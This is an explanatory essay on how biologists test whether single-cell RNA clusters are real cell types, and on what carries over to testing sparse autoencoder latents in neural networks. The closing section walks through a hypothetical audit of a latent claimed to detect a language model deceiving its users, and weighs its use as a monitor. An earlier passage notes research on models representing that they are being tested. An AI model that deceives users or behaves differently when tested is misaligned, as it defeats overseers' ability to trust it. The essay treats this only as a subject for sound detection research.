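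Software can remove stray RNA, but researchers don't agree on which program to use. *Benchmarking ambient RNA removal across droplet and well-plate platforms* tested six programs on mixtures of human and mouse cells, where any mouse RNA in a human cell must be contamination. Two of the programs added counts that weren't in the data. Correction can therefore introduce errors, so it is safer to check important clusters in tissue as well.

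### When laboratories share a procedure

The false immature oligodendrocytes would pass most tests that use only RNA counts. The stray molecules are in the count matrix, so the cluster can reappear when the random seed changes. Count splitting would put some of these molecules in the training set and some in the test set, so the difference would be significant in both. If another laboratory isolates nuclei in the same way, neurons will contaminate its glia too, and MetaNeighbor could then match the two false clusters with a high AUROC.

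More datasets help reveal an error only if they differ in the step that causes it. Caglayan and colleagues exposed the contamination using data from laboratories that had first separated glia from neurons. Kersey, Acri and Dabin (2026) compared three ways of isolating nuclei from brain tissue, a routine step, and found that the method affected both the amount of stray RNA and the apparent proportions of cell types.

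To judge a replication, we need to know what the two laboratories had in common. One mouse brain atlas used cells and the other used nuclei, so comparing them is a good check for artefacts of dissociation. But both relied mainly on droplet equipment from the same company, 10x Genomics, so the comparison is a weaker check for doublets and stray RNA. The fly atlas dropped three clusters because less than 1% of their cells came from one of the other laboratories' datasets. This filter can remove an artefact of a single laboratory, but it keeps artefacts that the laboratories share, and it could discard real cells that one of them lost during preparation.

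Shared procedures also make a failure to replicate hard to interpret. Most earlier datasets lacked the committed progenitors, so someone judging by the number of datasets would have concluded that adult brains don't have them.

Evidence can also lose its independence over time. The atlas builders had clustered the cells by RNA alone, so French and colleagues could use location to test their matches. They expect biologists to increasingly use location to define types. Clusters built partly from location will tend to be localized whether or not they are cell types, so testing them will require some other measurement.

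## How biologists reach agreement on cell types

Biologists tested the ionocyte with staining, lineage tracing and knockouts, but few of the thousands of clusters in a brain atlas will ever be tested that thoroughly. For most clusters, biologists rely on consensus, a word that covers three different kinds of evidence: several algorithms group the same cells together, several datasets contain the same groups, or specialists agree on a name.

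### When algorithms agree

The program SC3 combines many runs of a clustering algorithm to find groups that recur across them. It measures the distance between cells in three ways (Euclidean distance and two kinds of correlation) and runs k-means many times on simplified versions of these distances. Like chooseR, it then records the fraction of runs in which each pair of cells shares a cluster, but it keeps all the cells in every run and varies the analysis. Suppose two of three runs group four cells as {A, B} and {C, D}, and the third groups them as {A, B, C} and {D}. A and B score 1, C and D score 0.67, A and C score 0.33, and A and D score 0. A final round of clustering on these scores returns {A, B} and {C, D}.

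Researchers still have to choose the number of clusters. *Multivariate meta-analysis reveals global transcriptomic signatures underlying distinct human naive-like pluripotent states*, a study of human stem cells, tested a wide range and chose 40 as "arguably" the best because the table then showed clean blocks along its diagonal.

Combining methods doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. Duò and colleagues built consensus clusterings from several methods and found that these were typically no better than the best method included. However, several of the best methods, such as SC3, already combine many runs, which may leave less to gain. A consensus could still be useful on a new tissue, where nobody knows which method is best.

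A more basic objection is that methods can agree because they make the same mistake. If five methods each had a 30% chance of making the same false split, and their errors were independent, all five would make it 0.2% of the time. If the error came from something they share, such as stray RNA in the counts, all five could make it 30% of the time. SC3's runs all use the same counts, the same cells and k-means. Nearly all of them would split the evenly filled rectangle of points in the same place, and the table would show two clear blocks.

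Li, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Decision level integration of unimodal and multimodal single cell data with scTriangulate*, therefore don't count votes. Their program, scTriangulate, takes several rival clusterings of the same cells, which may come from different algorithms, resolutions or kinds of measurement, and scores every cluster in each of them. By default it uses three scores:

- how many of the cluster's cells are closer to its own centre than to any other cluster's
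- how specific its marker genes are to it
- how well a classifier can recognize its cells

Each cell belongs to one cluster in every clustering. The program chooses among these clusters using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to every possible group of the other players. For example, if there are two players, and one scores 3 alone and adds 1 when it joins the other, its Shapley value is 2. If a chosen cluster keeps only a small part of its original cells, the program drops the cluster and reassigns those cells.

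Li and colleagues tested this on simulated cells with three very distinct populations and two similar ones. They supplied four clusterings, ranging from too coarse to far too fine, none of them entirely correct. scTriangulate recovered all five populations by combining clusters from different clusterings, while three ordinary consensus methods did not. Its advantage over voting is that it can select a correct cluster even if only one clustering contains it.

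The scores still use the data that formed the clusters, though. If an algorithm cuts a single bell curve in half, every cell is closer to the centre of its own half than to the centre of the other, so the first score is perfect. Requiring specific marker genes gives some protection against such false splits. Adding surface proteins or DNA accessibility (which stretches of DNA are open for use) also helps, as long as those measurements were not used to form the cluster.

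Results on real cells are also hard to judge. On blood cells with three kinds of measurement, scTriangulate agreed with a reference atlas better than its competitors. On another blood dataset, it agreed less well than some of the single clusterings, which Li and colleagues attribute to real subtypes missing from the reference. They support this with marker genes and similar clusters in other data, so they may well be right. But if we credit a method for matching the reference and also treat mismatches as discoveries, we can't use the reference to detect over-clustering. Dune merges clusters until several clusterings agree better, so it has the opposite bias and can lose a real subtype that only one method found.

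### Pooling data from many lungs

Comparing data from different laboratories can reveal mistakes that algorithms share. *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease* (Sikkema, Ramírez-Suástegui and colleagues, 2023) describes the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which combines 49 datasets with 2.4 million cells from 486 people. Its core consists of 14 datasets with 584,444 cells from 107 people. The laboratories had labeled their cells with different names and at different levels of detail, so Sikkema and colleagues first translated the labels into a shared five-level hierarchy.

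They then compared 12 methods for combining the datasets and clustered the result. For each cluster, they calculated the entropy of its cells' original names, which rises as the names become more mixed. Entropy was low in 61 of the 94 clusters and high in the other 33. High entropy can mean that laboratories named the same cells differently, or that the cluster consists of doublets. In the immune cluster with the most disagreement, many cells labelled as monocytes or macrophages turned out to be a kind of dendritic cell.

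Sikkema and colleagues named all the cells again, using the original names and the opinions of six experts. The new names matched the original ones for 41% of cells, were more specific for another 28%, and were substantially different for the remaining 31%. That is a lot of disagreement for a well-studied organ, but it is disagreement with the new consensus, which can also be wrong.

The final list has 61 cell types, each found in at least four of the 14 datasets. Pooling helped most with rare types. Only seven of the laboratories had identified ionocytes, and only two had identified tuft cells, which made up 0.01% of cells under the original labels. After the re-annotation, rare types like these appeared in up to three times as many datasets, partly because some of the cells had originally been labeled as other types, such as monocytes.

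The atlas also contains six cell types that were new to the human lung or that only individual studies had recently described. One is a group of 335 smooth muscle cells that have the gene *FAM83D* active in every dataset where they occur. However, their share of the cells depended strongly on how the laboratory collected the tissue and separated its cells. Some procedures may lose these cells, or some may produce them, and we can't tell which from pooling the datasets alone.

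The method of combining the data also mattered. Harmony, which Antonsson and Melsted recommended, and one of Seurat's methods both failed to separate the rare types into their own clusters. Sikkema and colleagues chose scANVI, which uses cell names as input when it positions the cells. This gives it more information about rare types, but it also means the clusters are not fully independent evidence for the names.

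A large reference can also correct claims from small studies. An earlier lung cancer study proposed *ACKR1* as a marker of blood vessel cells in tumours. In the atlas, the gene was also active in the veins of healthy lungs, so it seems to mark veins in general.

### Four levels for the mouse brain

The lung atlas combined work by many laboratories, whereas the Allen Institute for Brain Science generated a new dataset for the whole mouse brain and analysed it with a single procedure. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sequenced about 7 million cells, kept 4 million, and grouped them into four nested levels, with 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. This is the whole-cell atlas that French and colleagues compared with one made from nuclei.

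The program kept dividing the cells as long as any two clusters differed clearly in at least eight genes. A gene counted only if it was active in at least 40% or 50% of the cells in one cluster, depending on the chemistry version, and in a much smaller share of the other. Yao and colleagues also removed more than a thousand clusters that looked like doublets or damaged cells.

Several results support the finest level, some more strongly than others:

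- **Classification.** When a classifier learned the clusters from four fifths of the cells, it put 87% of the remaining cells in the right cluster, for the median cluster. For subclasses, the figure was 98%. This is double dipping again, since the labels came from the same RNA data.
- **Different mice.** The median cluster has cells from 14 mice, so few clusters can be the peculiarity of one animal.
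- **Location.** In a separate experiment, the team measured 500 genes directly in brain slices and matched about 4.3 million cells to the clusters. Every subclass and supertype had a specific location, as did many of the clusters.

Location is the best of this evidence because the clustering did not use it, although Yao and colleagues did consider it when they adjusted some of the higher groupings. But the evidence supports "many" clusters at the finest level, not all, which fits the weak matches that French and colleagues found between the two atlases.

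Harris and colleagues found in the hippocampus that more cells gave more clusters. In the whole brain, however, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had more clusters than the cortex and related areas, which supplied far more cells. The number of clusters therefore does not depend only on the amount of data, though more cells from the same region might still have given more clusters. Yao and colleagues say that some clusters may not be true cell types and that the scheme may need revision.

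### Names and identifiers

If a classification will be revised, other databases need a way to refer to its categories that still works afterwards. The Cell Ontology, a public dictionary that began in 2004, provides this for cell types. It had 3,228 terms in its December 2025 release (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025, *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*). Each term has a definition with references, a list of synonyms and a permanent identifier. For example, CL:0002063 identifies a cell in the lung's air sacs that editors now call a "pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell". Many older papers use the name "type II pneumocyte", but a search for either name leads to the same identifier.

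The ontology also records how terms are related. A term can have several parents, so goblet cells of the windpipe count both as goblet cells and as cells of the windpipe's lining. A search for T cells can return data labelled with any of more than 60 narrower terms. A biologist who isn't sure which kind of T cell a cluster contains can label it "T cell", which is less specific but correct. CELLxGENE, a large public collection of single-cell data, requires the ontology's identifiers for every dataset.

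Most terms have traditional definitions, based on a cell's structure, location and function. The editors are more cautious about types that biologists know mainly from RNA. Where possible, they look for other evidence, such as location or shape. They also require that the type come from an atlas combining several sources, or from several independent atlases, and that specialists agree on the reference dataset. The entry links to a particular version of that dataset and lists marker genes, with scores for how reliably they identify the type. Tan and colleagues treat every link between an RNA type and a traditional one as a hypothesis and document the evidence for it.

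Types that don't yet have a stable reference mostly go into a separate Provisional Cell Ontology. Names there can suggest properties the cells lack. "L4 IT" neurons were named partly after layer 4 of the cortex, but atlases now use the name for similar neurons in regions that have no layer 4. The editors have tried calling such groups "L4 IT-like". That is more accurate, but nobody else uses it, so they could instead keep the familiar name and record the exceptions.

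A hierarchy can mislead in a similar way. Tan and colleagues warn that a marker gene for a general cell type may be inactive in a rare subtype. Software that assumes every subtype inherits the marker would then be wrong. Likewise, a neural network latent for words that start with S can be inactive on "short".

This process lets others see what a label meant, what evidence supported it, and which datasets to change if it turns out to be wrong. It doesn't show that a type is real, because a permanent identifier can refer to a mistake and a committee can agree on one. The editors do revise their classifications. They used to classify endothelial cells as a kind of epithelial cell. When they separated the two to match what most biologists meant, software automatically reclassified more than 40 types.

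The most recent large effort follows this model. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) covers brain regions involved in movement and draws on more than 17 million cells from humans, macaques and marmosets, along with existing mouse data. The consortium named the types in each species separately, aligned them across species, and then revised them using location and Patch-seq. For instance, it split three clusters of one kind of neuron into types found in different places. The consortium is now adding its types to the Cell Ontology, with a written rationale for each match.

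### Language models as annotators

Naming clusters by hand is slow, and language models are trained on much of the literature that annotators consult. In *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Hou and Ji (2024) gave GPT-4 the marker genes of clusters from hundreds of tissue and cell types and found that its labels agreed strongly with those of human annotators. *Advancing automated cell type annotation with large language models*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which accuracy exceeded 80–90% for most major cell types.

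Finer cell types are harder to identify than broad ones. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the top ten marker genes of each cluster and found that the models identified the broad families of cells. In *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, a human expert using the annotation program CellTypist was the most accurate, slightly ahead of the best AI agent. Several agents with more elaborate designs did worse than GPT-4o writing its own code for the task.

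Accuracy also depends heavily on which genes the model is given. *MAT-Cell* (2026) uses debate between several copies of a model to choose each label. With a small open model, it named human cells correctly 75% of the time when given genes that distinguished them from other cells, but only 26% when given their most active genes. Newer models have outscored all of those in these tests, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

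However, a model can match the experts and still be wrong. The 80–90% figure comes from a comparison with Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human organs. *A systematic overview of single-cell transcriptomics databases, their use cases, and limitations* reports that 10% of the heart cells in this atlas were labelled as hepatocytes, which are liver cells. A model that gave those cells the same label would be counted as correct. Models also learn from the same papers as the experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from someone who has checked the tissue.

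The Cell Ontology's editors use language models to draft definitions and check references, but a person reviews every change. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that people with less expertise are more likely to accept a wrong definition from a model.

### Can early mistakes become permanent?

Most automatic annotation uses label transfer, in which a program compares new cells with a reference atlas and gives each one the name of the reference cells it most resembles. When Sikkema and colleagues transferred labels from the lung atlas to a new dataset, 68% of the cells got the right label and 14% got a wrong one. The program marked the other 18% as unknown because their labels were too uncertain.

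Label transfer can copy errors from the reference into new datasets. If some heart cells are mislabeled as hepatocytes in a reference, similar cells in later datasets may get the same label. According to *scExtract*, label transfer also can't identify a new cell type, whichever reference one uses. Tan and colleagues note that some popular tools, including CellTypist, label cells of a new type as the most similar known type.

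Pooling those datasets could make the damage worse. The lung atlas revealed mislabelled cells because laboratories had given the same cells different names. If all 14 datasets had taken their labels from one reference, the clusters would have had low label entropy even where the labels were wrong, and the reference's errors would have looked like agreement among 14 independent sources.

Defenders of label transfer can reply that a reference can be revised, and that uncertainty shows where. In the lung test, the uncertain cells were mostly in transition between types or of types missing from the atlas, such as red blood cells and cartilage cells. Sikkema and colleagues then clustered the new cells together with the core. Four rare types from the new dataset formed their own clusters, and three of these also contained core cells, which could now be given more specific labels. *Single-cell reference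 mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies* similarly updated the atlas's hierarchy with data from patients with lung fibrosis.

The reply is convincing for cells that look unfamiliar, but not for cells that closely resemble mislabelled cells in the reference, because the program will give those cells the wrong label with high confidence. To find these errors, someone has to cluster the new data without the old labels or check the cells in another way. Versioned references and recorded evidence help people trace such errors once somebody notices them, but don't prevent them.

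### Catalogues and benchmarks for latents

Interpretability researchers have public catalogues too. The best known is Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent of many published autoencoders. A page typically shows the text that most activates the latent and an explanation written by a language model. This makes claims about a particular latent easy to check, and anyone can cite the page.

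But the address on Neuronpedia identifies one latent in one autoencoder. If someone retrains the autoencoder with another seed, the same feature may get a different number or not appear at all. This is like having a permanent identifier for cluster 7 of one laboratory's analysis but none for the ionocyte. A Neuronpedia explanation is also closer to a first annotation than to an entry in the Cell Ontology. There is no shared rule for how much evidence a feature needs before it gets a name, and latents from different autoencoders have no accepted reference to match them against.

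The main shared benchmark is *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, with a results browser on Neuronpedia. The tests include probing, scoring explanations and measuring absorption. In one test, a classifier learns from biased examples, such as a set where all doctors are men. The benchmark then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

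These tests often disagree. Chanin compared how different scores ranked the same autoencoders. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for autoencoders of quite different designs, but only 0.08 for four similar versions of the nested design. Seven of the 34 scores reliably distinguished these four versions, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version ranked first with each of the three training seeds.

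Chanin also ran versions of some tests on artificial data with known features. When many latents were removed, autoencoders that had recovered the true features less well tended to score higher on the test for biased classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built this data for *SynthSAEBench*, using 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. They describe the benchmark as a minimum test, since an autoencoder that fails when the features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. One autoencoder design reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

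Even a reliable benchmark would only rank whole autoencoders. Biologists working on the lung atlas checked whether several laboratories had found each cluster, what they had called it and whether specialists accepted the name. Neither Neuronpedia nor *SAEBench* does this for individual latents, so a researcher who finds a latent for "make sure" can read its page and look up its autoencoder's scores, but can't look up whether anyone else has found the same feature.

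## Which practices carry over to network features

Nobody can look up who else has found a latent for "make sure", but a researcher can still test it the way biologists test a cluster. The case for doing so is an argument from precedent with three premises:

1. Both fields infer categories from unlabelled data, using methods whose settings change the result.
2. In cell biology, certain practices exposed categories that were false.
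3. The conditions that made those practices work also hold for neural networks.

The earlier sections support the first two premises. Biologists showed, for example, that a published group of immature oligodendrocytes consisted of glial nuclei with stray RNA, and that three supposed classes of hippocampal neuron were probably one. The last premise is the weakest, because each practice depends on different conditions.

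### Do the conditions hold?

Rerunning a method can expose a false category only if chance helped to produce it. Chance often helps to produce latents, and reruns are easy because the network and the text remain available. As with clustering, however, reruns can miss errors that recur, since an autoencoder with too few active latents may mix the same features every time.

An unstable latent isn't necessarily false. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 true features. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to their best-matching latents, but the latents of two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because each run used its spare latents differently.

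A null model has to lack the structure being tested for and keep everything else. Biologists can only approximate this with simulated cells, whereas interpretability researchers can randomize the actual network and give it the same text. Holding out data also works better for latents than for clusters.

Replication across individuals is harder to transfer. Two mice both have chandelier cells because they inherited the same developmental programme, so a cell type that appears in only one is suspicious. Two networks trained separately have no common ancestor, so a feature missing from one may still be real in the other. Replication on the same network by people who use other texts and methods does carry over. Most autoencoders share a training objective that favours absorption, so one result from a method with a different objective may be stronger evidence than ten reruns with new seeds.

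Researchers can record a network's activations exactly, so they don't have to worry about stray RNA or doublets. But biologists can check RNA against a cell's proteins or shape, and interpretability researchers have no second kind of measurement to check against. Explanation scores, similarities and probes all use the same activations. Independent evidence has to come mainly from changing the network and observing its output, which is much easier than disabling a gene in an animal.

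Such experiments need error estimates as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied circuits, the sets of connected parts that give a network a particular ability. Even when calculated exactly, a connection's effect varied a lot between inputs. Resampling the inputs or changing a setting often gave a quite different circuit.

Checking results against prior knowledge carries over least well to networks. Anatomists had described chandelier cells long before anyone could sequence them, so a clustering method that missed them was clearly at fault. Researchers can check autoencoders against human concepts such as parts of speech or first letters, but nobody knows in advance which of these a network uses. But researchers could easily copy the Cell Ontology's practice of recording the evidence for every name now.

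### Measuring consistency

Song and colleagues want researchers to make consistency between runs a standard measure of quality. They propose a score computed by pairing the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, then averaging the similarities, ignoring their signs. If three pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the score is 0.75.

For TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, the average similarity score was about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose found much lower shares of matching latents, but they measured the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two results are compatible. Song and colleagues also chose the settings with the highest consistency for each kind of autoencoder, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one.

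Similarity varied widely around the average. The rarest latents had a similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most common had 0.96. Paired latents with similar directions usually had similar explanations too. When a language model rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Song and colleagues ask researchers to report consistency routinely, ideally broken down by how often latents are active, and to build shared benchmarks for it. They accept a single run for exploration but want researchers to support claims about causes or safety with measurements of stability. Reporting consistency seems clearly worthwhile. They also suggest using it to choose the settings, which is riskier because consistent latents can still be mixtures.

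### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure its errors, then compare it with alternatives and report their uncertainty.

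The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. All four apply to latents:

| Failure | Example with latents | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate varies | A latent disappears with another seed | More runs and more data |
| No allowed explanation fits well | The network doesn't store a property as a direction | Allowing other kinds of explanation |
| Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different runs cover the same subspace with different directions | New interventions, or reporting the whole set |
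| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A good explanation score serves as evidence that the network uses a feature | Testing what the claim is about |

Consistency scores mainly address the first of these failures. They can show that several sets of directions fit equally well, but running more seeds won't determine which set the network uses. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit rather than picking one arbitrarily.

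A comparison with null models may need only 20 randomized versions of a trained network. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some of the suggested controls, such as rotating the activations at random, take little computing, but a control that needs a new autoencoder requires a training run each time. The paper exempts exploratory work from the framework because the purpose of such work is to suggest hypotheses.

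### Do features only have to be useful?

The strongest objection to these practices is that latents are tools, so if removing a latent makes a model less biased, it may not matter whether that latent corresponds to anything the network really represents. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting first, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

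Usefulness is a good defence of many claims about latents. Someone who uses latents to search documents, steer a model towards baseball or find a hypothesis to test has what Hennig calls a constructive aim, and needn't show that the latents are unique or would reappear on a rerun. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a claim of usefulness still needs a control. For example, if a random direction reduces a model's bias as much as a latent does, the reduction isn't evidence that the latent is useful.

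The defence doesn't cover claims beyond the task used to test the latent. It can't show that a latent explains why a model gave an answer, or that a list of latents is complete. Above all, it can't support a claim that a model lacks a certain feature.

The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites research by Anthropic on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that it is being tested. If a researcher finds a latent for this and removing it changes the model's behaviour, the finding is useful even if the latent is imperfect. If they find none, the model may still have the feature. The autoencoder's training text may have contained no tests, other latents may have absorbed the feature, or this run may have missed it. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, features that shared a plane appeared in only about a quarter of runs. If runs are independent,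 five runs would all miss such a feature about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

### Autoencoders on models of cells

Both problems arise in single-cell foundation models, neural networks trained on the RNA counts of millions of cells. Geneformer, for example, receives a cell's genes as a sequence ordered by relative activity, much as a language model receives a sequence of words. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on these models can compare the latents with decades of biological findings, but no comparable reference exists for most latents in a language model.

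In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025), Claye, Marschall and colleagues studied two models, scGPT and scVI. To find the genes that drive a latent, they took a cell in which it was active and a similar cell in which it wasn't. They copied the second cell's value for each gene into the first, one gene at a time, and measured how much the latent's activity changed. An immunologist then tried to name latents and ordinary neurons without being told which were which, and a program compared the genes with a database of biological processes. Latents were easier to interpret than neurons, but neither the immunologist nor the program could interpret nearly half of the latents.

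Claye and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two separate collections of immune cells. Some latents matched closely across the collections, more often for scVI than for scGPT. In one matching pair, the two latents had none of their ten most important genes in common, but the genes came from the same family. A match across collections is better evidence than a match across seeds, because the cells are different too.

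Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, automatically labelled more than 100,000 latents from Geneformer and scGPT. A statistical test checked whether the 20 genes that most activated each latent were unusually common in any entry of five gene databases. Depending on the layer, 29–59% of the latents got at least one label. For 50 well-labelled latents in Geneformer, removing a latent affected the genes named by its label more than other genes, by a median factor of 2.4.

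The study then looked at how the latents changed in cells where a laboratory had turned down a single gene (CRISPRi data). For each of 48 transcription factors, Kendiukhov checked whether the latents that changed were related to the genes that factor is known to control. The match held for only three factors. With an autoencoder trained on more tissues, it held for five, none of them among the original three. The database of known targets is incomplete, which could explain some of the failures, but it probably doesn't explain why the two autoencoders succeeded on different factors.

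Kendiukhov also grouped the latents with the Leiden algorithm at a single resolution, 1.0, and found 141 groups in Geneformer. Most unlabelled latents shared a group with labelled ones, but Kendiukhov acknowledges that this may have been almost unavoidable with only 6–12 groups per layer. Choosing a resolution is therefore a problem when clustering latents, as it is when clustering cells.

A follow-up removed latents from one layer and recorded which latents changed in later layers. Kendiukhov used the results to predict whether turning down one gene would raise or lower another. The follow-up's preprint reported that 56.4% of the predictions had the right direction, "marginally above the 50% chance level". But chance is higher than 50% here. If 85% of the predictions and 59% of the real changes are decreases, the two agree 56% of the time even when they are unrelated (0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15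 × 0.41).

The published version, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), corrects for this. The predictions were then only 0.03 percentage points better than chance in one cell line and 0.35 in another. They did slightly better, by about one point, for genes that the transcription factor binds directly. Yet the measured effects of removing latents were very reproducible, correlating at 0.97 or higher between samples of 50, 100 and 200 cells.

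A latent can therefore be stable and affect the network even if we can't learn from it what controls a gene in a living cell. Kendiukhov rightly treats these as separate questions. The results don't count against the latents being features of Geneformer, which may just have learned which genes tend to be active together. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found latents for technical effects as well as biological ones. A latent for a technical effect can correctly describe the network even though it represents a laboratory artefact.

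Choosing latents by their labels also affected the results. When Kendiukhov started from the best-labelled latents, 52% of the connections joined latents that shared a label, compared with 22–26% when starting from randomly chosen latents and 8.5% expected by chance. Kendiukhov therefore traced every active latent in one layer in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026). Eight of the 20 latents with the most connections had no label, which is roughly in line with the 46% of all tested latents that had none. A study restricted to labelled latents would have missed all eight.

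### An audit of a "deception feature"

Suppose a researcher collects 500 transcripts in which a language model deceives its user and 500 in which it is honest. One of 16,384 latents is active in 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones, and the researcher concludes that this latent is the model's deception feature.

This claim is invented, but Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims about reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. Inserting a few words associated with a latent into non-reasoning text activated 45–90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No latent met all the criteria for a reasoning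 feature.

Ma and colleagues think sparsity is partly responsible. Suppose reasoning adds 1 to the activations along the direction for "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that vary with the argument. Together, the 100 directions contribute as much to the squared length of the change as "wait" does. But if the sparsity penalty removes everything below 0.2, only the latent for "wait" remains. The model may still represent reasoning, but not in a single latent. The same could be true of deception.

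An audit of the deception claim could go through these steps:

1. **Try new transcripts.** The researcher chose the latent using the same transcripts that support the claim. With only five of each kind, about 16 latents would separate them perfectly by luck if every latent were active in a random half of transcripts. With 500 of each, a shared topic is a more likely problem. If the latent fails on new topics, the claim fails with it, and we know only that the latent separated the original transcripts.

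2. **Change the words.** The auditor adds words such as "secretly" to honest answers, includes honest summaries of fraud trials, and rewrites deceptive answers in neutral language. A latent that follows the words rather than the deception isn't a deception feature. It may still be good for finding text about deception.

3. **Compare lies with mistakes.** If the latent is just as active when the model gets something wrong by accident, it represents falsehood at most. This is where the lack of known categories hurts, because someone has to establish that the model had the right answer. Asking the same question in a neutral setting helps but doesn't prove it.

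4. **Randomize the network.** The auditor trains an autoencoder on a randomized copy, gives it the same transcripts and again picks the best latent. If that latent separates new transcripts equally well, the original result is no evidence that the model learned to represent deception. The latent still describes a difference in the text.

5. **Train other autoencoders.** These should differ in seed, dictionary size and training method. If the latent has no counterpart, or several latents divide its work, there is no basis for calling it "the" feature. It could still be a useful direction within a region that the network uses.

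6. **Remove it.** The auditor puts the model in situations where it usually deceives, and removes either the latent or a control latent with similar activity. If deception continues as before, the claim that the model relies on this latent fails, but the latent may still accompany deception and help to detect it. The result needs an error estimate. A fall from 80 to 76 deceptive answers out of 200 is two percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −8 to 12 if the answers are independent. That settles nothing.

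7. **Look for deception without it.** One well-established kind of deception during which the latent stays silent is enough to rule out "the model's deception feature". If the latent has passed the other tests, it is still a feature that the model uses for some kinds of deception.

That weaker claim may be enough for a monitor, depending on how common deception is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and the latent performs as well as it did on the original transcripts. It flags 90 deceptive answers and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are deceptive. A team that can check 5,085 answers by hand might still find this worthwhile. But the team can't treat the other 94,915 answers as honest, because they include ten deceptive answers of the kinds it tested and an unknown number of any other kind.
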